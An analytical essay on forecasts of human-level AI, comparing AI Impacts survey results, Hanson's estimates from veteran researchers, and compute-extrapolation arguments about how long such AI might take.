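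The 2022 data could be especially useful because AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey and asked those who took part the same questions again. Some researchers should therefore have judged the same area twice, six years apart, which never happened in Hanson's survey. Someone who had worked in an area for six years in 2016 and answered 13% should have answered 26% in 2022, if progress continued at the same pace and their idea of human level stayed the same. A higher figure would suggest that progress had sped up. Another 13% would mean that the area had made no progress since 2016, that the person now placed human level further away, or that the percentage had never measured distance to human level.

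## What do experts say when they are asked for a date?

Most people who took the 2016 survey never saw the fraction question and instead gave dates, like the experts in nearly every other poll. The table lists the main surveys that asked for dates, with the wait counted from the year of each survey.

| Year asked | Survey | Respondents | What has to arrive | 50% date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
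| 1972 | Michie | 67 | Computers with adult human intelligence | 2022 | 50 years |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | About 27 years |
| 2016 | Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 352 | HLMI | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2016 | Same survey | 352 | FAOL | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 738 | HLMI | 2060 | 38 years |
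| 2022 | Same survey | 738 | FAOL | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2023 | Same survey | 2,778 | FAOL | 2116 | 93 years |
| 2024 | Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 1,580 | HLMI | 2042 | 18 years |
| 2024 | Same survey | 1,580 | FAOL | 2098 | 74 years |

The first two dates are median answers. Michie's is coarse because his respondents divided roughly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The other dates come from averaged probability curves and shift a little when the researchers rerun the analysis. Grace and colleagues now give 2136 as the FAOL date from the 2016 survey, while the original paper's 122 years would make it 2138. The 2024 figures are the ones Portfolio reports. The respondent counts cover everyone who took part, but fewer people answered each question. In 2023, 1,714 people dated HLMI and 774 dated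 FAOL.

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by thirteen between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the wider pool probably didn't cause the change. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay, moved only one year earlier on average. If people worked out their HLMI date from the tasks that machines still have to master, the two sets of forecasts should have moved by more similar amounts.

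### From three answers to one date

Each respondent in the AI Impacts surveys gives three points on a curve, in either the fixed-probability or the fixed-year format. The last fixed year is 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 years ahead for FAOL.

The researchers fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to these points. The curve starts at zero in the year of the survey, climbs, and levels off toward 100%. Two numbers determine it, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time.

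Take a respondent in 2023 who gives FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. These are the median answers in the raw data, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates. The following gamma curve comes very close to all three:

probability after *t* years = 1 − (1 + *t*/94) × e^(−*t*/94)

The curve gives 0.5%, 2% and 10% at the three dates and reaches 50% after 158 years, in 2181, but the last year this respondent considered was 2073. The probabilities after 2073 depend on the shape of the curve, and a different curve through the same three points could reach 50% in 2100 or in 2400. For people who answered in this format, a 50% date for FAOL is mostly an extrapolation by the analysts.

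Fitting also distorts some of the answers that people gave. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three. In one case Adamczewski shows, a respondent put the probability at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve puts it at 99.98%. He traces the worst misfits to the researchers' measure of error, which treats a miss of five percentage points the same near 50% as near 100%, even though moving from 94% to 99% is a much bigger change in belief than moving from 50% to 55%. However, the overall result barely changed when he used flexible curves that match every answer.

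The next step, averaging, matters much more. The researchers average everyone's probability for each future year. They can't sensibly average the years themselves, because a few people give enormous numbers. Among those who said when FAOL would have a 50% chance, the mean answer was 784,000 years and the median was 70.

Averaging probabilities prevents this, but it gives odd results when opinion is divided. Suppose 45% of respondents are nearly sure that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2060, and the other 55% are nearly sure that this won't happen before 2200. The average stays at about 45% for 140 years and crosses 50% only after 2200. If 6% of respondents switch to the optimistic group, the average crosses 50% by 2060. Real opinion about FAOL is somewhat like this. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, many respondents' probabilities cluster near zero and many others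 near 100%. The FAOL date can therefore jump by decades without most people changing their minds, which may partly explain why it went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. The same division produces a very long tail. In Adamczewski's rerun of the published method, the average doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

### Two wordings of the same question

Experts' forecasts depend heavily on whether they are asked for years or probabilities, though this should make no difference to a person with settled beliefs. In 2023, people who were given fixed probabilities and asked to name years for HLMI gave answers that average out to even odds in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. The published figure of 24 years weights the two groups equally, because nobody knows which wording yields better forecasts.

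In 2016 and 2022 as well, asking for the probability by a fixed year produced later dates than asking for the year at a fixed probability. The same happened for other milestones, such as machines that could do the job of a retail salesperson. Among people asked when the chance of this would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Among those asked for the probability by 2043, only about half said 50% or more. People were assigned a wording at random, so the two groups should have held the same views on average.

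Individuals disagree even more than the two groups do. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, answers ranged from 7 to 50 years, excluding the earliest and latest 15%. Respondents may not realize how far apart they are, since only 10% told Grace and colleagues that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI.

Adamczewski recommends against reducing the survey answers to a single year. He pools the HLMI and FAOL answers and uses the median probability for each year instead of the mean, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and only moderate confidence in the pooling. The pooling seems hard to justify as a description of what anyone believes, since 2073 lies between two sets of answers that are decades apart. But he found that reports of the survey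 mention the HLMI result far more often than the FAOL result, so most readers have seen only the earlier date.

### Why all occupations take so much longer than all tasks

Respondents placed full automation of labor (FAOL) later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. The two should arrive at about the same time, because HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation.

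In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to sit unused for several generations, with machines already doing AI research better and more cheaply than humans for two of them. Probably few respondents believe all of this. The 2023 response counts suggest that separate groups answered the two questions, so no individual had to reconcile the dates.

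Careless answering can't account for much of the difference. Random mistakes would blur both sets of answers without pushing FAOL later in four surveys running. The gap doesn't come from a few absurd replies or from curve fitting either, since it is plain in the median answers before any processing:

| Question in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
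| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the gap between the two forecasts, because a respondent who expected war or a ban on research would give a later date for FAOL. But respondents would have to think disruption was very likely. If FAOL has a 30% chance within 20 years when science proceeds normally, and no chance otherwise, the overall figure drops to 2% only if disruption is about 93% likely. Perhaps a few respondents are that pessimistic, but the typical respondent is not.

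Another possibility is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" and of mental work when they read "task". Robots have lagged behind software, so this would lead people to give later dates for FAOL. The survey contains some evidence against this explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care practitioners with 56 and management with 49. Health care includes surgeons, whose work is partly manual, but the list as a whole doesn't suggest that respondents were thinking mainly of manual work.

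Respondents may also have estimated when machines would be adopted, although they were asked to consider only feasibility. Hospitals and courts could keep human staff for decades after machines could do the work, which would explain a long delay. It would also explain why people treat two nearly identical definitions so differently, because "full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a description of an economy and "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) like a description of a machine. But a fixed adoption delay fits the forecasts poorly, because it would move the whole FAOL curve later by about the same amount. In the averaged 2023 forecasts, FAOL reaches a 10% chance in 2037, ten years after HLMI, but reaches a 50% chance 69 years after HLMI. For adoption to explain that difference, respondents would have to disagree greatly about how long it takes.

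The order of the questions could also matter. People dating FAOL had just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named one of the hardest occupations to automate and dated that too. After giving a late year for that occupation, they could hardly give an earlier one for all occupations. People dating HLMI had no such list, and may have pictured a very capable general system without looking for the one task it couldn't do. This explanation seems the most convincing, because both definitions depend on the hardest case and only the people dating FAOL were asked to think of one. AI Impacts could test it by asking some people about HLMI after the same list of occupations, or about FAOL without the list.

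If this explanation is right, the FAOL date may be the more considered answer to nearly the same question, though news coverage rarely mentions it. But thinking of a particular occupation may also have led people to imagine its licensing rules and customers, which the question asked them to ignore. The survey offers no way to separate the two effects.

Asking experts for a date can also produce a wait of around a century, as Hanson's method does. In the 2023 survey, the date question for FAOL gave 93 years. The journal version by Grace and colleagues includes a result from the fraction question that their earlier preprint leaves out of its discussion of past progress. At a constant pace, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years. That is far from the 93 years for FAOL but close to the 24 years for HLMI, much as the two methods had agreed in 2016.

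### Who takes part

The response rate was 21% in 2016, about 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10%. AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 of those replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in an online forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter called lilly doubted the survey's value because 85% of those invited had not taken it. Researchers who aren't worried about AI might never have opened it, and might have answered differently if they had.

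AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey this large. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but based on that analysis, the team expected about 10% when more than 20,000 people receive invitations. A similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. This is a fair defense of the team's effort, but it does little to answer lilly, since a sample with an ordinary response rate can still be biased.

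Its account of how people came to take part is more relevant. The team wrote to every author it could reach at the six venues, offered $50, sent reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered one continued to the end. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so few people can have quit because the questions annoyed them.

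AI Impacts also checked whether people alarmed about AI had inflated the results. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence about the risk answers, but it doesn't show whether the dates are biased. A researcher who expects HLMI soon may be more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about the future of AI than one who thinks it is centuries away, and a vague invitation wouldn't reduce that difference.

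Differences in who takes part may make the surveys' dates too late or too early. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as invitees in general, and in 2023 they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. A fully representative sample would therefore give a slightly earlier date. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. If those researchers share the optimism of the people who run their companies, this may also make the dates too late. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of this kind may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

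None of these biases can explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, or between the two answer formats, because respondents in each comparison came from the same pool and were assigned their questions at random. AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" and puts this first among the survey's serious weaknesses.

### The 2026 expert panel

The most recent large source of dates, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys a wider group, made up of computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

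LEAP's experts disagree as widely as AI Impacts' respondents do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey of the panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. One quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the averaged forecast gave AI even odds of solving such a problem by 2050. According to Portfolio, the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

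The 2026 round also asked about the timing of a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. For an earlier LEAP report, panelists had estimated what share of the panel would later say that each of several scenarios for AI in 2030 matched events best. Surveyors ask this kind of question when there is no objective answer, so that forecasts can eventually be scored. But the institute presented the estimate for the rapid scenario as though it were the probability of rapid progress.

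The two can differ a good deal. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 15% chance, that 80% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and that 13% will choose it even if it doesn't. She should then predict an average share of

0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 13% = 23%

Another expert might think rapid progress has a 30% chance but expect panelists to judge it more strictly, with 70% choosing the scenario if it happens and 3% if it doesn't. He should also predict 23%, although he considers rapid progress twice as likely as the first expert does.

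The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after the blogger titotal and others objected. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute now writes that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the rapid scenario fits best.

A small poll from October 2026 suggests that researchers can struggle to agree even on what AI has already achieved. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the technology site Cybernews. The poll defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and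 about 4% thought it impossible. About two-thirds therefore believed AGI was already here or expected it within five years. But 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views.

The poll had so few respondents that it is weak evidence about researchers in general. Its definition is also much looser than that of HLMI, which requires "every task", because a system can fail at some tasks and still manage a "wide range" of them. Still, the respondents were judging systems they could already use, and more than a fifth of them thought the target had been met, while most of the rest expected it to be met in the future.

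## Is a judgement of past progress a better guide than a predicted date?

Hanson accepts that experts usually predict human-level AI within 40 or 50 years, but he doesn't believe them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put it at least a century away, and perhaps several, because he trusts what experienced researchers say about the past more than what they say about the future. Bergal (2019), one of the two interviewers, thinks this estimate explains much of Hanson's disagreement with people who want to prepare for the risks of AI now. Hanson compared their efforts to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field to study nuclear war.

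### Near and far questions

Hanson thinks that people give simple, confident answers to broad questions about the distant future. For example, people say yes when asked whether they will have a happy marriage. When asked whether things will go well with their partner next week, they think of everything the two of them still have to sort out, even though a happy marriage consists of weeks that mostly go well. Similarly, researchers asked when AI will reach human level rely on a general theory about AI, but a researcher asked about progress on problems they have worked on for twenty years remembers everything that still doesn't work.

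Hanson also thinks experience keeps people from being too impressed by demonstrations. In the 1960s, some people assumed that a machine able to play chess could do anything. People were tempted to draw a similar conclusion after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. An experienced researcher could list the simplifying assumptions that made the problem manageable, such as fixed rules and a board that is always in full view. In 2019, Hanson said he would be very surprised to meet a researcher with broad experience who thought human-level AI was almost here.

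Hanson also argues that experts contradict themselves. He recalled that they predicted waits longer by "like a factor of two" when the question was about jobs. In the 2016 survey the difference was larger, at 122 years for all occupations and 45 for all tasks. Hanson sees no good reason for the two dates to differ, because he said that if computers can do everything more cheaply, they will.

The contradiction shows that at least one of the dates is wrong, but not that the fraction answers are right. On Bayesian Investor, McCluskey responded to the same result by becoming less confident in both early and late predictions, and widened his 90% range for the arrival of human-level AI from 10–300 years to 8–400. No one has tested the fraction question by asking it in two equivalent ways. Those answers might well conflict too, since the 2016 medians are consistent with people giving much the same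 percentage whether they are judging five years or twenty.

The later date for jobs does fit Hanson's theory, though. The people who gave it had just been thinking about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about particulars should bring obstacles to mind.

### How strong is the psychological evidence?

Hanson's marriage example illustrates construal-level theory, the theory that people think more abstractly about things that are more distant. Things can be distant in time or space, socially distant, or unlikely. People think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of two people's love, but the day before it they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Hanson's argument depends on this effect and on abstract thinking making people too confident in simple predictions.

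*Predicting the near and distant future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) provides the closest evidence for the second effect. In one of its four studies, participants predicted the results of psychology experiments and were more confident in predictions based on theory when the experiments were further off. In the other three, participants predicted their own test scores. When the test was further off, they ignored whether the questions would be multiple choice or open-ended and relied on how much they thought they knew about the subject. Ignoring the format resembles a forecaster's overlooking practical difficulties, but none of the participants were predicting when a technology would arrive, and we can't infer from greater confidence whether a predicted date is too early or too late.

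The evidence for the first effect has become much weaker. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) repeated two well-known experiments and ran two new ones modelled on them, with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories. In the experiment on distance in time, 2,941 participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each of 19 everyday actions. Locking a door, for example, could be described as putting a key in a lock or as securing the house. Participants who imagined the actions in the near future chose the abstract description for 9.09 of the 19 actions on average, compared with 9.41 for those who imagined them in the distant future.

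That difference is 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 experiment. An experiment would need almost 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, while the median earlier experiment had 70. The abstract descriptions also tended to sound more positive, but adjusting for this raised the estimate only to 0.12. A 2015 review of published experiments found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction, but Calderon and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that corrects for bias in the literature and puts the effect near zero.

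Defenders of the theory dispute the replication. According to *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, many participants were inattentive or not native speakers, some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and the instructions about distance were weak or confusing. Its reanalysis of some of the data and its new experiment both show an effect of distance in time. The effect may be real, but an argument about AI forecasts shouldn't rely heavily on it. The replication's participants had an average age of under 22 and were thinking about everyday actions, so the dispute doesn't settle how experts think about their own field.

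Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't clearly favor the fraction question. That question is near only in that it concerns work respondents know. Twenty years ago is also distant, and respondents have to compare progress since then with human-level ability, which lies at an unknown point in the future.

The AI Impacts surveys are a more direct test because they asked researchers from the same pool both questions. If asking people about their own area makes them notice obstacles, the fraction question should produce longer waits than the date question for HLMI. In 2016 the two medians matched, and in 2023 the fraction question gave the shorter wait, 19 years compared with 24. Rough parity in one area is easier to reach than HLMI, and that difference could hide some of the effect Hanson describes. Still, changing the question alone clearly did not turn decades into centuries. The long waits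 came from people with long careers, so Hanson's case depends mainly on his claim that veterans judge the remaining distance better.

### Casual conversations and systematic surveys

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander called Hanson's choice of informal conversations over large surveys an extreme example of "isolated demands for rigor". He meant that Hanson applied a strict standard only to unwelcome evidence, since Hanson had accepted much thinner evidence about brain emulation. Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, *Alexander on Age of Em*, mostly discusses whether a civilization of brain emulations ("ems") would be worth having. Hanson called the likelihood of that scenario an "auxiliary" topic on which he claimed less expertise, and he did not defend his choice of survey.

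McCluskey responded on Bayesian Investor to the objection, pointing out that Hanson did his informal survey to get an outside view from experts. Poor sampling can produce almost any result, but people also make large mistakes when they ignore the outside view, which forecasters are reluctant to use. To decide which side was right, McCluskey looked to the work of Philip Tetlock, who studies what makes forecasters accurate, and the statistician Nate Silver. He concluded that he had asked the wrong question. Tetlock advises forecasters to balance the inside and outside views, and finds that the best predictor of becoming a superforecaster is a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving. McCluskey's advice was to be glad of having two approaches and to look for more.

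This is sensible, but it leaves open how much weight each approach deserves. If a forecaster gives equal weight to Hanson's 372 years and a survey date 40 years away, the ordinary average is 206 years. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, is 122 years. Neither calculation corrects for an unrepresentative sample.

Forecasters can ask Hanson's question and still meet Alexander's standards, because whom to ask and what to ask them are separate decisions. The 2016 team asked the fraction question of systematically selected authors, and the median wait fell to 36 years. Hanson can still object that most of them were too new to the field, and the answers from the eight who met his twenty-year standard implied a much longer wait. He would need a systematic survey that includes a few hundred veterans from all of AI, not only machine learning.

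### Which subfields have to succeed

Hanson's figure also depends on treating the median subfield as representative of AI as a whole, an assumption that reflects his view of intelligence. He told AI Impacts that most of the value in industry and education comes from many specialized tools and little from the few general ones, and that he expects minds to be similar. He compared the brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code, in which 100 lines account for 90% of the running time. Someone who understood those 100 lines would know what the program was doing most of the time, but would still be missing nearly everything that makes it work.

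If he is right, general ability requires success in almost every subfield, and the median is too optimistic. His own list suggests by how much. Ranking its fifteen usable answers by the wait from 2020 gives the following:

| Share of the answers that must reach human level | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|
| A third (5 of 15) | About 175 years |
| More than half (8 of 15) | 372 years |
| Four-fifths (12 of 15) | About 376 years |
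| All 15 | Almost 4,000 years |

Raising the requirement from 8 answers to 12 adds only four years, because so many people said 5%. The last three answers, on computer-assisted training, robotic grasping and human-understandable explanation, add more than 3,000 years. A forecaster who thinks AI needs everything on the list therefore has to rely on its least precise answers.

All of this applies when a subfield is a set of tasks. The median can be badly misleading when a subfield is a method, which is the other meaning McCluskey distinguished. Suppose researchers are pursuing ten methods that they hope will produce general intelligence. After twenty years, nine have covered 5% of the distance and one has covered 25%. At those rates, the median method needs another 380 years, but the best one needs only 60. Once it succeeds, researchers will abandon the other nine. The method that eventually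 works may also be one that nobody has tried yet, which a survey of existing subfields can't include.

Relying on the fastest subfield on Hanson's list would be just as wrong. Two experts thought that computers had matched or surpassed people at constraint satisfaction since the 1990s, but this didn't solve language or robotics. One method makes the others obsolete only if it also works on their tasks. Forecasters would do better to ask how far the most promising method has come on the tasks it handles worst. Neither Hanson nor the 2016 team asked this. Hanson's list also mixes tasks, such as grasping, with areas that are closer to methods, such as knowledge representation.

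### One large jump or many small ones

Even if the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years, the chance of seeing it within a lifetime depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps.

At one extreme, everything depends on a single discovery that is equally likely in any year. An average wait of 200 years then means a chance of 1 in 200, or 0.5%, each year. The chance that the discovery comes within 60 years is

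1 − 0.995^60 ≈ 26%

At the other extreme, where progress is steady, Hanson said the wait might be 10% shorter or longer than expected, which here means 180 to 220 years. In that case, the chance of reaching human level within 60 years is practically zero.

Intermediate cases are easy to calculate if we assume that AI needs a certain number of equal jumps, one after another, each arriving at random. The average total wait is 200 years in every row:

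| Jumps needed | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 60 years | Standard deviation of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 200 years |
| 2 | 2% | 12% | 141 years |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2% | 89 years |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.1% | 63 years |
| 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 20 years |

The last row has about the spread that Hanson describes. But the risk of an early arrival is already small with five jumps, when progress is much less smooth.

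These figures assume that we know how far there is to go. Suppose instead that progress is perfectly steady but the wait is equally likely to be 50 years or 350. The average wait is still 200 years, but the chance of arrival within 60 years is 50%. Hanson acknowledges that if we had no idea how close we were, the time of arrival would be fairly random even without unusual jumps. He relies on the judgement of veterans that we are "not almost there". That may be enough to rule out arrival within five years, but ruling it out within 60 requires much more precise knowledge of the distance.

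As evidence that progress is not very lumpy, Hanson points to the history of innovation, where most of the value usually comes from many small improvements. The best locomotive available has improved in some jumps since about 1800, but the largest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, he also cited a paper in *Science* showing that most fields have the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Bigger advances attract more citations, so if machine learning were unusually lumpy, he would expect a few of its papers to receive an unusually large share of citations.

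Hanson added a caveat to the post that citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field, not on how big it is. Every field would then have the same citation distribution, however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely. *Lumpiness*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, raises another gap in the argument. Matching distributions would show that machine learning is as lumpy as other fields, but those fields may already be quite lumpy, since a few papers get far more citations than the rest.

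The same page describes how small steps can have a sudden result. Many insights may do little for a system until the last one completes it, like a missing gear in a machine. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many improvements added nothing to the yield until together they produced 22 kilotons. Hanson's account of human evolution is similar. He thinks our ancestors became modestly better at watching, imitating and talking to each other, until they crossed a threshold and could accumulate culture.

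A threshold doesn't necessarily bring the date forward, because the steps before it still take time. But it is a serious problem for fraction-of-distance estimates, because experts judge progress by what systems can do. A field could have most of the necessary insights while its systems still showed only a tenth of human ability.

Hanson has also argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, about AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that discarded everything people knew about Go and played better as a result. Yudkowsky saw this as strong evidence for sudden progress. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, although two large jumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He told AI Impacts that he would also reconsider if a better architecture, the overall design of an AI system, improved performance by a factor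 of 10 or 100, whereas an improvement of only 10% wouldn't let the team that found it leap far ahead.

### When the past stops being a guide

Hanson considers past progress relevant to forecasts only while the field's problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. In 2019 he saw the excitement about AI as another in a series of booms, after those of the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. Each time, he said, people pointed to impressive demonstrations as proof that this time was different.

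Hanson suggested watching for a real change in the American job market. Workers in about 800 job categories had rated how automated their jobs were at various times over twenty years. He found that the features predicting automation had hardly changed, and that more automation had almost no effect on wages or the number of employees. A break in that pattern would suggest that such a change had begun, but it would probably appear late, because AI can improve a good deal before employers reorganize work around it.

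The people and incentives may have changed earlier. The writer J. Storrs Hall suggested that AI progress sped up when much of the research moved from universities to industry. McCluskey thought it likely that something important had happened, but was less sure that AI was approaching human intelligence any faster. He compared the change to the spread of hypertext, which was extremely fast in the early 1990s because the internet had made hypertext cheap to distribute, although the software itself became only slightly more powerful.

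In Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that a larger economy and more money for AI research should make future progress faster than past progress. Hanson argues in his book that extra funding usually produces much less than a proportionate increase in progress, but Alexander objected that the paper cited for this was about government funding of agricultural research. McCluskey noted that Hanson also cites a study of total research spending in 30 countries, but he doubted that such papers could settle whether AI progress would slow down. Progress can still accelerate despite diminishing returns, for example if four times the money doubles the pace.

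One of Hanson's own examples makes it harder to assume a constant yearly pace of progress. He recalled an analysis of Go programs in which AlphaGo was ahead of the trend by date but on trend for the computing resources behind it, which made it look less like an exceptional jump. The analysis also suggests that progress in Go tracked computing resources rather than time, so a forecast in years would also have to predict how fast those resources grow.

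## Can past progress be extended in a straight line?

While Hanson's experts were watching their fields, computing became far cheaper. In July 2021 Mark Xu, who works on AI safety, argued that extending the experts' pace for centuries also means extending this trend, which leads to a forecast that can't be right. Xu developed the argument from interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future of AI, and sent Hanson a draft but got no response.

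### Ten percent of the way to a fortune

Xu starts with an example about savings. One dollar that grows by 10% a year becomes $1 billion after about 217 years and $10 billion after about 241. A saver who wants $10 billion and measures her progress in dollars is therefore 10% of the way there after 217 years, with only 24 years to go. If she assumes a constant pace, she will expect to need about 2,174 years in total, which is nine times the actual time.

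She could count tenfold increases instead. It takes ten of them to turn $1 into $10 billion, so she is 10% of the way when she has $10, after about 24 years. Multiplying the unrounded figure by ten gives the correct total of 241 years. For anything that grows by a constant percentage, a straight line works on a logarithmic scale like this one but fails badly on a linear scale, such as the number of dollars.

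### The computing behind a 372-year wait

Xu assumes that the compute available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's survey. Two trends account for most of this growth. The amount of computing a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 7.7 years, the rate assumed in the 2016 questionnaire, or about 400-fold over twenty years. The world economy grew by 3.5% a year, so a project that took a constant share of it could spend twice as much by the end. Together they give a factor of about 800.

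If both continued for the 372 years implied by Hanson's survey, the growth would be:

spending: 1.035^372 ≈ 10^5.6

computing per dollar: 10^(372/7.7) ≈ 10^48.3

both together: about 10^53.9

Xu rounds these down to 5, 48 and 53 orders of magnitude. The starting point is 10^23 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3, so the largest training run at the end of the wait would use 10^76 FLOP. Without the rounding, it would use closer to 10^77.

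The growth rate of the economy makes little difference to the total. Open Philanthropy says gross world product currently doubles every 20 to 30 years, while Hanson says about every 15. Over 372 years, those rates would increase spending by 3.7 to 7.5 orders of magnitude, and cheaper hardware would still provide the other 48. Xu also leaves out any rise in AI's share of the economy, although the compute used for the largest deep-learning models had been growing tenfold a year for several years. Including such a rise would further increase the total.

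### More computing than evolution used

Xu argues that 10^76 FLOP is an absurd amount by comparing it with what evolution needed. Natural selection produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so people who can design things deliberately should not need vastly more computing than evolution used.

The best-known estimate of evolution's compute is researcher Ajeya Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, which counts the calculations performed by all animals with nervous systems. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collects criticisms of that figure. One alternative starts from all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth and applies Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, to get at most 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves assume that nature converted energy into computation no more efficiently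 than the human brain or body does, which lowers the bound to between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP.

Other criticisms raise the estimate. Intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck, and people can only ask the question on a planet where it did evolve. Allowing for this adds as much as six orders of magnitude. The highest figure in the collection is for simulating the whole planet molecule by molecule.

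Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates the largest training run that the power available to American data centers could support by 2030.

| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training run that US power could support by 2030 (Epoch AI) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Evolution, according to Cotra | 10^41 |
| **Extending the 142-year estimate from the 2016 veterans** | **10^43** |
| Upper bound from all sunlight reaching the Earth | 10^45 |
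| Evolution, with the largest allowance for luck | 10^47 |
| Molecular simulation of the whole Earth | 10^60 |
| **Extending Hanson's 372-year estimate** | **10^76** |

Hanson's estimate is 35 orders of magnitude higher than Cotra's and 16 higher than even the estimate for the molecular simulation. These estimates of evolution's compute are very rough, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

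Physics rules out 10^76 FLOP as well. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could become about 6.5 orders of magnitude more energy-efficient before reaching Landauer's limit, at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, one run of 10^76 FLOP would use the lifetime energy output of nearly three trillion stars like the Sun. The paper also estimates that chip production could grow by about 5 orders of magnitude on Earth, and by another 9 using all of the Sun's energy. Together with the efficiency gains, this comes to about 20 orders of magnitude, compared with the 53 in the extrapolation. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further gains.

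Xu acknowledges that the extrapolation goes past physical limits. If every 5% of progress required another thousandfold increase in compute, the increases would run out and human-level AI would never arrive, so the limits alone are no reason to expect AI sooner. However, the comparison with evolution makes such a requirement hard to believe.

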